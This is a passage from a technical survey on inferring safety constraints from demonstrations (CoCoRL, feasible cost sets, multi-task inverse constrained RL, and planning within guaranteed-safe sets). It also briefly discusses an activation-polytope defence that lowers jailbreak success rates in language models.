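Knowing the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one demonstrator likes both corridors equally and another gains an extra point from corridor B, but both must split their trips evenly. No shared penalty could make the even split optimal for both without a constraint, because it would have to keep the corridors equal for the first demonstrator and cancel a one-point difference for the second.

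### The gridworld experiments

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. Each grid had four constraints with randomly chosen limits. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds and compared CoCoRL with three IRL methods:

- Average IRL infers a reward for each demonstrator and adds the average to the new reward.
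- Shared Reward IRL infers a separate reward for each demonstrator and a common penalty at the same time.
- Known Reward IRL receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the penalty.

They also included an idealized form of imitation learning, which stores exact copies of the demonstrated policies and uses the one with the highest return for the new reward.

CoCoRL produced safe policies in all three tests, and their return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. Lindner and colleagues report that none of the three IRL methods learned safe policies, including the one with access to the true rewards. However, an additional plot for the unchanged grid shows that two of these methods learned safe policies with more demonstrations, though with poor returns.

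Imitation did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the original task and when the goals moved. This was expected because the rewards were linear in the features, so the best point of the hull was always a demonstration. The original task was also fairly easy, since the demonstrators had the same goal cells and their rewards for those cells varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 around a mean of 1.

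In the third test, the demonstrators' moves were random a fifth of the time, while every move in the new grid went as intended. Some copied policies became unsafe in the new grid, but CoCoRL's stayed safe.

### The driving experiments

The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way intersection. Each demonstrator had the goal of turning left, turning right or going straight, and had random preferences about speed and heading. A policy optimizer generated the demonstrations. Four constraints limited the share of time steps on which bad events could occur.

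| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Driving too fast | 20 per cent |
| Driving too close to another car | 20 per cent |
| Colliding | 5 per cent |
| Leaving the road | 10 per cent |

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. With fewer, the hull was sometimes so small that the optimizer couldn't find a policy inside it. The car then stood still before the intersection and earned a return of zero. The optimizer tries random controllers and moves towards those that violate the fewest constraints, so its failure doesn't prove that no safe policy exists.

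Standing still is safe here because Lindner and colleagues supplied a controller that keeps the car still. The consistently low constraint violations therefore come partly from trips on which the car did not move. They did confirm that every policy the optimizer found inside the hull was truly safe. The driving results cover only five random seeds.

The IRL policies earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, but they violated constraints that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and safe distances. On the original task, imitation beat CoCoRL because it copied the demonstrated policies perfectly and didn't need the optimizer.

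In one transfer test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL learned to do this safely, while imitation could only turn. This success depended on the choice of features. The simulator had nine, including one for each destination, but Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four that record bad events, in effect assuming that the destination didn't matter for safety. With all nine, every demonstration would have had a value of zero for going straight, so every policy in the hull would have had that value too.

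In the other transfer test, the surrounding traffic changed from defensive to aggressive drivers. Copied policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL's policies remained safe.

### Safety on average and on every run

CoCoRL guarantees that the expected cost stays within its limit, but a single run can exceed it. Suppose a hospital robot's policy produces features (1, 1) on three runs out of four and (0, 0) on the fourth. Its feature expectations are (0.75, 0.75), halfway between two of the demonstrations, so CoCoRL certifies the policy. On three runs out of four, however, the features total 2, above the limit of 1.5. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same general point, that constraints on expected cost cannot certify individual actions.

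If costs are never negative, a limit on their average still limits how often bad runs occur. For example, if a car collides on at most 5 per cent of its steps on average, then at most one trip in ten can have collisions on half its steps or more. A car that had one such trip in ten could satisfy the collision limit in the experiment, though few people would call it safe.

The guarantee covers every run if the expected cost is zero. If no demonstrated policy can ever cause a collision, every policy in the hull has zero expected collisions and so collides with probability zero. However, zero expected cost is difficult to establish. A policy that completes 200 trips without a collision could still collide on up to about 1.5 per cent of trips, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

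### The right features and changed dynamics

The proof also assumes that every true cost is linear in the features. Suppose a learner records only a robot's average sideways position. One demonstration passes a pillar on the left and another mirrors that path on the right, so their positions average to zero. Driving straight into the pillar also gives an average of zero, so the learner certifies that path as safe. Features that record how often the robot visits each cell would prevent this error, because neither demonstration visits the pillar's cells.

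Adding features makes it more likely that the true costs are linear in them, but it also leaves fewer new policies inside the hull, as with the destinations at the intersection. If the demonstrations vary in only some directions, the hull is flat. Lindner and colleagues then allow a small tolerance in the other directions, so a policy can fall slightly outside the hull, where the exact guarantee no longer holds.

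The learned constraint is a convex hull of safe feature expectations, so it remains valid when the dynamics change, as long as the costs, the limits and the meaning of the features stay the same. Any policy whose feature expectations in the new environment lie in the hull is safe. A demonstrated policy may no longer be safe, because the same actions can produce different feature expectations under the new dynamics. This is why imitation failed in both tests with changed dynamics.

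The planner must therefore measure each policy in the new environment. At the intersection, the optimizer did this by running many candidate controllers, some of which presumably violated the constraints. That is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road, because the guarantee covers only the final policy.

In the new environment, the agent may also have no policy that falls within the hull. The change in the grid avoided this problem, because an agent in the predictable grid could reproduce the old pattern of visits by moving at random a fifth of the time. If the demonstrators had used the predictable grid instead, they might never have entered a restricted cell, while an agent whose moves sometimes go wrong can't always avoid it. The planner would then have no policy in the hull. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, or new tasks with rewards that no demonstrator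 had.

### From policies to language models

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply this geometry to text generation. They treat each word or word fragment as an action and look for a polytope, a region with flat faces, that contains the model's internal activations for safe text. If the activations leave this region, their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), moves them to a nearby point inside it before the model produces the next word.

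Chen and colleagues cite CoCoRL as their motivation, but their method doesn't keep CoCoRL's guarantee. Computing an exact hull takes too long with thousands of activation values, so they fit a polytope's faces to examples labelled safe or unsafe. The fitting penalizes examples on the wrong side but doesn't forbid them. On test data, the polytope classified 84 to 91 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the model. The method for moving activations back into the safe region is also only approximate.

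The connection to expected costs is also weaker. CoCoRL averages features over everything that a policy might do, whereas SaP checks the activations for one piece of text. The average of two safe activations may not correspond to safe text, and SaP has no equivalent of choosing randomly between two policies to ensure that it does.

Chen and colleagues give a bound on how many examples are enough to learn a polytope, but the bound assumes that some polytope perfectly separates the safe and unsafe examples and that the learner can find it. They acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to verify and that the method lacks a rigorous theory.

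SaP worked well as a practical defence for some models. The table gives the average success rate of nine kinds of attack that try to make a model produce harmful text.

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92 per cent | 0.26 per cent |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 per cent | 3.25 per cent |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 per cent | 11.81 per cent |

Scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed. Under many attacks, though, the method could make Ministral-8B's output incoherent, so some of that model's improvement may come from nonsense rather than safe answers.

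Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) simplified the polytope in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. By extracting features differently, they needed only two faces for 12 of 14 categories of harm, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed 20 to 30 faces for all the categories together. Uehara and colleagues report accuracies of 96 to 99 per cent per category on one model, using test examples from the same dataset as the training examples, and leave resistance to attacks for future work. They also tried marking the inside of a cone as unsafe. The safe region outside the cone isn't convex, so even the argument that averages of safe points are safe no longer applies.

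### Later work on demonstrators with different aims

As of October 2026, no later method appears to extend CoCoRL's guarantee for demonstrators with unknown rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest successor. Its method infers the shared constraints and each demonstrator's preferences together. Knowing the preferences could help a learner identify forbidden policies, as it would have for (0.9, 0.9) in the hospital. But if the learner gets a preference wrong, it may infer a constraint against something the demonstrator just didn't want.

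*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also allows an unknown mixture of aims, but uses people's preferences instead of demonstrations. In other recent work, Papadopoulos and Vouros learn from safe demonstrations with unknown constraints, but return to the older assumption that the learner can observe the rewards.

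## Feasible cost sets in Markov decision processes, 2023 to 2026

CoCoRL doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards, but without them it can rarely prove that anything is forbidden. A learner that knows the reward can prove more. Theorists have worked out which costs such a learner should still consider possible, and they call these the feasible cost set. They adapted the idea from the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes an expert's policy optimal when there are no constraints.

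### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell described this set with linear inequalities in 2000. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues turned the inequalities into a formula in 2021. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli studied how accurately a learner can estimate the set.

The formula uses values and advantages. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows the expert. The advantage of an action is how much more reward the agent can expect if it takes that action once and then follows the expert. The expert is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage.

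Let $\zeta(s,a) \ge 0$ be the loss from taking action $a$ instead of the expert's action. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, and this must equal $V(s) - \zeta(s,a)$. Therefore

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a).$$

Any choice of values gives a feasible reward, as long as the loss is zero for the expert's actions and nonnegative for the others.

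Suppose a courier robot in a hospital travels from the depot to a ward, sometimes through a hall. Its reward is minus its travel time in minutes, with no discount. The expert takes the corridor and then the lift, 7 minutes in total.

| Place | Action | Leads to | Minutes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Corridor (expert) | Hall | 3 | 0 |
| Depot | Tunnel | Ward | 5 | +2 |
| Depot | Courtyard | Hall | 5 | −2 |
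| Hall | Lift (expert) | Ward | 4 | 0 |
| Hall | Ramp | Ward | 1 | +3 |
| Hall | Stairs | Ward | 6 | −2 |

With values of −7 at the depot and −4 in the hall, the formula correctly gives −3 for the corridor and −4 for the lift. But it gives at most −7 for the tunnel, whose true reward is −5. The true reward isn't in the feasible reward set because the expert avoids the tunnel for a reason unrelated to time.

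Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated dynamics change the feasible reward set only slightly. This result can fail if the learner also assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose one door leads to rooms A and B equally often, and another leads to B 51 per cent of the time and to A otherwise. If the expert picks the second door, B must be at least as rewarding as A. A learner that estimates the 51 per cent as 49 will infer that A is at least as rewarding as B.

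### Which actions must be costly

If the learner knows the travel times, it can look for a constraint that explains why the expert avoids the tunnel and the ramp. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal in the CMDP with that cost. They keep only the feasible cost functions that make the fewest actions costlier than the expert's.

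Consider first a hard constraint, where costs are never negative and the limit is zero. A safe policy then incurs no cost at all, and the learner can reason as follows:

1. The expert is safe, so every action it takes is free.
2. Suppose an action with a positive advantage were also free. The robot could take it, follow the expert from there, and earn more without incurring any cost. The expert wouldn't be optimal, so the action must be costly.
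3. An expert has no reason to take an action whose advantage is zero or negative. The expert is optimal whether or not that action is forbidden.

The corridor and the lift are therefore free, the tunnel and the ramp are costly, and the courtyard and the stairs are undetermined. Any cost function that fits this list makes the expert optimal, because no allowed action has a positive advantage.

With this argument, the learner can identify single forbidden actions, which it often can't do by comparing whole trajectories. The trip through the courtyard and up the ramp takes 6 minutes, compared with the expert's 7, but that comparison alone shows only that either the courtyard or the ramp is forbidden. The learner can infer that it is the ramp because it knows that the expert would take the lift from the hall.

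Defining the feasible cost set therefore requires knowing what the expert would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that earlier definitions of the feasible reward set assume this knowledge even for states the expert never visits. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) instead works from recorded data and defines a subset and a superset of the feasible rewards. For costs, only a superset would preserve the safety guarantee, as with outer approximations of a version space.

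### Why the minimal set is not the version space

Four sets of forbidden actions are consistent with the courier's behaviour, because the courtyard and the stairs could each be forbidden or allowed. Yue and colleagues keep only the smallest set, which forbids the tunnel and the ramp. Their conditions require every action with a zero or negative advantage to cost no more than the expert's action, so under a hard constraint the courtyard and the stairs must have zero cost.

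For hard constraints, their explicit formula for the cost reduces to

$$c(s,a) = A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the advantage in reward and $\zeta$ is now a weight. The weight can be any positive number for the tunnel and the ramp, and has to be zero where the advantage is negative. The size of the cost has no meaning here, since any positive cost forbids the action.

A planner that used this minimal set in place of the version space would treat the courtyard as guaranteed safe, although no demonstration supports that. In Mitchell's terms, choosing the minimal set keeps the general boundary and discards every stricter constraint set. Preferring minimal sets is common in this field. Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning as finding the minimal set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations.

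In two of the four gridworlds that Yue and colleagues tested, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones. They explain that the missing constraints made no difference to the expert's best route. Their informal account says that a different route with the same reward as the expert's must be unsafe, but their formal conditions assign zero cost to an action that ties with the expert's. A tie doesn't prove that the alternative is unsafe or that it has zero cost.

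### Budgets on expected cost

A budget limits average cost, so a better action need not be forbidden outright. Suppose each trip may wake two patients on average. Ignoring the ramp and the stairs, the corridor wakes two, the tunnel three, the courtyard one and the lift none. A robot that chooses the tunnel or the courtyard with equal probability wakes two patients and takes 7 minutes on average. It stays within the budget and does as well as the expert, even though it uses the tunnel on half its trips.

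If the courtyard wakes nobody, the robot can use the tunnel on two trips out of three and still wake only two patients on average, which cuts its average time to 6 minutes and 20 seconds. The expert is then no longer optimal, so this cost function isn't feasible. But it meets all the conditions that Yue and colleagues give, because the tunnel has a higher cost than the corridor and the courtyard has a lower one, so those conditions are not sufficient when the constraint is a budget.

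The missing condition is a common exchange rate between reward and cost. Under standard conditions and for a suitable $\lambda$, a constrained problem has the same optimal value as an unconstrained one in which the agent pays $\lambda$ units of reward for each unit of expected cost above the limit and gains $\lambda$ for each unit below it. An expert who spends the whole budget is optimal if some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

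$$A(s,a) \le \lambda \times \text{(extra cost of } a \text{ over the expert's action)}$$

for every action. The tunnel gains 2 minutes and wakes one more patient, so $\lambda$ must be at least 2. The courtyard loses 2 minutes. If it wakes one patient fewer than the corridor, $\lambda$ can be at most 2, and both conditions hold at exactly 2. If it wakes two fewer, $\lambda$ can be at most 1, and no value works.

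An expert whose expected cost is below the limit gives no evidence of this kind. Yue and colleagues prove that if some action would earn more reward than the expert's, the expert's expected cost must equal the limit. Under a budget, the learner should classify whole policies as safe or unsafe, as CoCoRL does, because the same action can belong to both safe and unsafe policies.

### A separate cost or a corrected reward

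The limit adds the same amount to every policy's total in the unconstrained problem, so the agent maximizes $r - \lambda c$. The learner could therefore learn a single correction to the reward instead of the cost. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. A correction is feasible if adding it to the known reward makes the expert optimal.

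For the courier, penalties of 2.5 minutes on the tunnel and 3.5 on the ramp are enough. Suppose cleaners then lengthen the trip through the corridor from 3 minutes to 6.

| What the learner kept | Route it chooses | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to the reward | Tunnel | 5 |
| The minimal cost | Courtyard and lift | 9 |
| All consistent hard constraints | Corridor and lift | 10 |

With the correction, the robot takes the tunnel because 5 minutes plus a penalty of 2.5 is still less than 9, even though the demonstration had shown that the tunnel is forbidden. With the minimal cost, it avoids the tunnel but goes through the courtyard, which may also be forbidden.

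Yue and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of two columns and five rows, with a discount of 0.7, a reward of 10 at the goal and a forbidden cell on the direct route. A correction of −3 on that cell makes the detour worth 2.401 and the direct route 1.9. In the new environment, the reward is 20 and moves from some cells are partly random. The detour is now worth 4.046 and the direct route 6.8, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have caused this, since the detour would be worth only 4.802 without the randomness. A correction of −6 also fits the original demonstration and would have kept the agent on the detour after the doubling. The failure depends on which feasible correction the learner chose, though a large enough change in reward can overcome any finite penalty.

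For separate costs under a hard constraint, every feasible cost function provably keeps the agent away from forbidden actions in the new environment, provided those actions would beat the expert's in both the original and new environments. The proof does not cover a forbidden courtyard that was too slow to beat the expert's route before the cleaners arrived.

They tested both approaches in four gridworlds. The goal was worth 1 in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, where the chance of a random move also rose from 5 to 10 per cent. In the new environments, the corrections led to unsafe policies, while the separate costs kept violations at zero and matched the expert's reward. The test puts the corrections at a disadvantage. The goal was the only source of reward, so multiplying its value by 15 doesn't change which route is best, and a user who also multiplied the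 correction by 15 would have prevented most of the unsafe behaviour.

The upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn separate costs is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for corrections, or 100 times with a discount of 0.9. This is because learning separate costs requires finding out which actions do better than the expert's, and a small error in an advantage close to zero can change whether an action is given a cost. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a correction always needs fewer samples.

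Under a budget, the separate cost also loses its safety guarantee, because new dynamics can offset an action's cost. Yue and colleagues argue that the separate cost still works better than a correction when only the reward changes.

### What changes when the dynamics change

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* identifies another obstacle to transfer. It argues that inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which the system can't avoid failure, instead of the failures themselves. For the earlier cart, a learner would mark position 3 with a speed of 2 as unsafe, although a cart with stronger brakes could stop in time. The paper suggests learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint marks as unsafe.

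Learned rewards have the same difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for many models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may give the wrong optimal policy under another, even when the two are very similar. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two experts with the same reward can be enough for transfer to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. With only one expert, the paper guarantees transfer only for small changes in dynamics.

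### Why one task forbids too much

The minimal cost set forbids as little as the evidence allows. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found the opposite tendency in methods that learn by playing a policy against a constraint. Their version for a single task is the game

$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi, r-\lambda c),$$

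where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. As in other inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner alternates between training the policy and changing the cost. Here the policy may incur no more of the current cost than the expert does.

One of the costs found this way provably yields a policy with at least the expert's reward and almost no extra violation of the true constraint. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. The guarantee applies to the policy on that task, and the learned cost may still be wrong elsewhere.

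Training methods often add randomness to encourage exploration, so the policy sometimes visits every state it can reach. The cost that separates this policy most sharply from the expert's then penalizes everything the expert didn't do. For the courier, it would forbid the courtyard and the stairs as well as the tunnel and the ramp. This is the strictest constraint consistent with the demonstration, and though cautious, it may prevent the robot from doing a different job.

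### Several tasks with one constraint

Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share dynamics and a constraint but have different known rewards. They add up the objectives of the tasks' games, using one cost $c$ for all tasks and a separate weight $\lambda$ for each. The learner considers only costs under which every expert is safe.

With hard constraints, an extra task can show that an action has zero cost, because some expert takes it, or positive cost, because some expert passes it up despite a positive advantage. On the day when the corridor is slow, going through the courtyard would save the courier a minute, so the courtyard is allowed if the expert takes it and forbidden if the expert stays in the corridor.

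Lindner and colleagues showed that a single shared penalty can be impossible even when the rewards are known. The separate weights avoid this objection. In the earlier two-corridor example, one demonstrator gains an extra point from corridor B. A penalty of half a point on B and a bonus of half a point on A would cancel that demonstrator's preference, and a weight of zero would leave the other demonstrator's rewards equal. The limit on each corridor is still necessary to keep the trips evenly split.

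Recovering the constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must use up its allowance. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would require 400 experts. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result, that with enough tasks drawn at random from one distribution, the learned policies are nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the safety guarantee is an average, extra caution on some tasks can offset violations on others.

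### The ant and the maze

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on single tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The robot had to obey either a speed limit or a straight boundary on its position, and the learner knew that the constraint was linear in the relevant quantity. They compared their method with an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method. The table shows averages over three runs, and the results for Kim and colleagues' method are from after ten rounds.

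| | Position, Kim | Position, adapted Chou | Speed, Kim | Speed, adapted Chou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the constraint | 0.000 | 0.311 | 0.006 | 0.246 |
| Reward relative to the expert | +72 | −385 | +47 | +28 |
| Violation relative to the expert | −134 | +1,958 | +22 | +135 |

The adapted method is quite different from the original. Hit-and-run sampling was impractical for trajectories with more than 1,000 steps, so the adapted method uses the higher-reward trajectories from a trained policy instead. It also replaces the integer program with regression, which removes the version space and its guarantee. The comparison still shows that retraining the policy after each change to the constraint works much better than estimating the constraint once.

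The multi-task experiment used a maze whose walls the ant could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting positions. A neural network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With data from all ten, the network approximately recovered the real walls, and the policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round. The results cover only the ten tasks used for training, so they don't test the claim about new tasks.

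They also trained ten networks separately and combined their outputs by average or maximum, but neither recovered the maze. Version spaces help explain why the maximum fails. Each network tends to mark the cells its own expert didn't visit as forbidden, so the maximum forbids a cell if even one expert didn't visit it. The minimum would allow any cell that at least one network marked as free, which is the rule the paper on backward reachable tubes proposes for different dynamics. But it would also erase a real wall if one network marked it as free.

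*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later adopted the multi-task method. Newer work on feasible sets appears to concern rewards more than costs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding less skilled experts to an optimal one can shrink the feasible reward set considerably, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers the case where no demonstrator is optimal. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, so that the reward it learns will transfer. In the courier example, a constraint learner could similarly close the corridor and the tunnel and watch whether the expert crosses the courtyard or refuses to make the trip.

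## How planners perform inside the guaranteed-safe region, 2020 to 2026

A robot that has inferred a guaranteed-safe set still has to find a route through it. This may require checking thousands of states, and the set may contain no route to the goal. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in simulation. In the clearest comparison, a simulated drone crossed a maze at about a fifth of the cost when its planner was allowed to leave the guaranteed-safe set, as long as the drone could see an obstacle in time to stop.

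### Precomputed volumes and single queries

In their 2020 paper on local optimality, Chou and colleagues describe two ways to plan with a version space. The planner can extract cubes of guaranteed-safe states beforehand, as in the 2019 method. It then checks a state just by comparing its coordinates with the sides of the stored cubes, which takes almost no time. Alternatively, it can store nothing and query the solver about each state as it comes up.

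The choice depends on how long the solver takes. Each query for the bartender arm took 16.4 seconds, so a planner that tested 1,000 states one at a time would need about four and a half hours. Chou and colleagues therefore extracted volumes and passed them to a random-sampling planner, which found new routes for the arm. For the quadrotor, they passed the volumes to a trajectory optimizer.

Chou and colleagues used single queries for the arm near the glassware, because their program for extracting volumes doesn't work with curved boundaries. Each query took only 0.073 seconds, so they put the solver inside the planner in place of its usual collision check. The planner found one new trajectory in 2 minutes and another in 6, enough time for at most about 1,600 and 4,900 queries respectively. This kind of planner tends to test states close to ones it has just tested, so they suggest starting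 each query from the previous answer to save time.

Volumes also cover the space between states, whereas a query certifies only a single state. If two consecutive positions lie in the same cube, so does the straight line between them.

In both arm tests, the guaranteed-safe set matched the true safe set, so the planner had the same routes available as one given the real constraint. These tests show that ordinary planners can use the inferred sets, but not how the planners perform when the sets are small. Chou and colleagues show examples of the new trajectories but don't report success rates.

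### The price of staying inside

In the workshop example, the true region lies between the polygon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3) and the triangle of plans that total at most 4 tonnes. Suppose the workshop wants to make as much paint as possible, so it maximizes $x_1$. The polygon allows 3 tonnes, and the true maximum is between 3 and 4 tonnes. Staying inside the polygon therefore loses at most one tonne, or a quarter of the best possible output.

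A planner that avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe plans would try to make 4 tonnes, but the workshop's actual mixer can handle at most 3. The cautious planner would therefore lose no output.

Whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose every maximum between 3 and 4 is equally likely, and the planner tries to make $3 + t$ tonnes. It succeeds with probability $1 - t$. If failure ruins the whole day's production, the expected output is $(3+t)(1-t)$, which is highest at $t = 0$, so the planner should stay inside the polygon. If the workshop can notice the overload in time and make 3 tonnes instead, the expected output is

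$$(3+t)(1-t) + 3t = 3 + t(1-t).$$

This is highest at $t = 0.5$, so the planner should try 3.5 tonnes and can expect 3.25 tonnes. A robot can likewise take the risk of leaving the guaranteed-safe set if it can detect a mistake and recover from it.

### When no plan fits

The workshop can always repeat an old plan, but a robot with a new start and goal may have no guaranteed-safe plan, and then it needs a fallback.

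The simplest fallback is a default action, usually to stop. In CoCoRL's driving experiments, the car stood still when the optimizer found no policy inside the hull. *CSymPlan* (2026) reports results for a similar rule on robot arms, though its planner computes the safe set from sensor data instead of demonstrations. If the planner can't certify a movement towards the goal, the arm holds its position or ends the task. In 30 trials on a real Franka arm, it reached the goal 27 times, stopped three times and never violated a constraint. In simulation it succeeded in 94 per cent of trials, also without violations.

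*CSymPlan* reports these results as 100 per cent "safe resolution", a measure that counts stopping as well as success. A robot that never moved would also score 100 per cent, so the success rate matters just as much. Thirty hardware trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Another fallback, which Chou and colleagues suggest, is to avoid only the guaranteed-unsafe set. If the learner has no evidence from optimality, that set is often empty, and the planner then ignores the unknown constraint.

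A planner can also weigh the consistent constraints against one another and choose a route that most of them allow, as in the uncertainty-aware method that Chou and colleagues published later in 2020.

### Building a belief over the constraints

The learner needs a description of the whole version space to weigh the constraints. Suppose a crate's bottom left corner is at (0, 0), and the learner knows that its width and height are each between 1 and 3 metres. A demonstration passed safely through (2, 2), so the crate can't be both wider and taller than 2 metres. On a graph of width against height, the consistent crates form an L-shape with an area of 3.

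Chou and colleagues cover such a set with boxes:

1. Find the largest box of parameters in which every member fits the demonstrations. For the crate, this could be all widths from 1 to 2 with all heights from 1 to 3, an area of 2.
2. Store the box and remove it from the search.
3. Repeat until no consistent parameters remain. Here the second box contains widths from 2 to 3 with heights from 1 to 2, and the search ends.

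The solver can test a whole box at once because a linear condition is hardest to satisfy at one of the corners. If the box has centre $\theta$ and half-widths $s_i$, the condition $a \cdot \theta' \le b$ holds for every $\theta'$ in the box exactly when

$$a \cdot \theta + \sum_i |a_i|\, s_i \le b.$$

The solver chooses the centre and half-widths together to make the box as large as possible. Chou and colleagues prove that if the search ends, the boxes cover the entire version space, and that the search always ends when the unsafe set is a union of boxes. For other shapes, they cover the version space with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat faces.

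The learner then distributes probability over the boxes. In the experiments, Chou and colleagues treat all consistent parameters as equally likely, so the crate is in the first box with probability two thirds. This assumes that a demonstration was equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal.

### Planning with the belief

Suppose a plan passes through (1.5, 2.5). The crate blocks this plan only if its width exceeds 1.5 metres and its height exceeds 2.5 metres. Among the consistent crates, crates that large make up an area of 0.25 out of 3, so the plan is safe with probability 11/12.

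This calculation is hard when a constraint has many unknown parameters. Chou and colleagues therefore have the planner choose a trajectory and a set of separate parameter boxes together. The trajectory must be safe for every constraint in the boxes, and the boxes must contain at least the required share of the probability. They prove that, under the belief, any plan found this way is at least as likely to be safe as the user requested. A better plan may exist, because the constraints that allow the best trajectory may not fit exactly into boxes.

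The planner can either look for the plan most likely to be safe or trade safety against cost by minimizing

$$\frac{\text{cost of the plan}}{\text{probability that it is safe}}.$$

A plan with cost 10 and a probability of one half of being safe scores 10/0.5 = 20, so the planner would choose a plan with cost 18 that is certain to be safe. This ratio would equal the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the robot could keep making independent attempts at the same cost. But after a failure, the robot updates its belief and plans again, because the obstacle hasn't moved and the same plan would fail again.

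If the robot bumps into the crate at (1.5, 2.5), it learns that the crate is taller than 2.5 metres and therefore at most 2 metres wide. The point (2.5, 1.5), which had a 1/12 probability of being unsafe, is now certainly safe. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a collision on the right of an obstacle would similarly remove the uncertainty on the left.

Replanning can be slow, so the robot can prepare plans for possible discoveries before it sets off. To limit the number of plans, Chou and colleagues consider only a limited set of sensor readings, look only a few discoveries ahead, and assume that the learner has modelled every obstacle that appears.

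This method works directly with the infinite set of consistent constraints, but it needs fairly simple dynamics and constraints. For harder problems, Chou and colleagues draw a finite sample of constraints and use existing planners, without the guarantee on the probability of safety.

### A drone with an unknown thrust limit

The first test of the method used a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight. From one demonstration, the learner had to infer the six sides of an obstacle and a limit on the squared control input. Squared inputs up to 97.85 were guaranteed safe, and those between 97.85 and 100 were ambiguous. The quadrotor had to reach a new goal within 30 time steps, but no plan could reach it in time while satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstration.

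The planner produced a trajectory that flies over every possible obstacle but may exceed the control limit. The table compares this trajectory with two alternatives, using true constraints drawn at random from the version space.

| Planner | Average number of violations |
|---|---|
| Weighs all the consistent constraints | 0.54 |
| Samples constraints until no plan can satisfy them all, then uses the last plan found | 1.30 |
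| Avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe set, with a small margin | 9.10 |

Covering the version space took 3.3 seconds and planning took 1.1.

Under the belief, the first plan had a 69.10 per cent chance of being safe. In 500,000 simulated trials, the drone reached the goal without a violation 69.05 per cent of the time. The close match shows that the planner calculated the probability correctly. The trials don't test the belief itself, because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution the planner assumed, and real obstacles may be distributed quite differently.

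The violation count also assumes that the drone survives each violation. The simulated drone could detect a bump or an excessive input, switch to another plan and continue. One bump might end a real drone's flight, and a plan with a 31 per cent chance of a violation would be unacceptable.

### An arm with an unmodelled obstacle

The second test used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations revealed part of the shelf, and the learner assumed a single box-shaped obstacle. The first plan went around the region where the shelf might be, but hit a smaller box on the lower shelf that was missing from the learner's model.

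A planner confined to the guaranteed-safe set could have made the same mistake, because the hypothesis class didn't contain the true obstacle. After the collision, no single box fitted all the evidence, so the learner added a second box. The arm then reached the goal.

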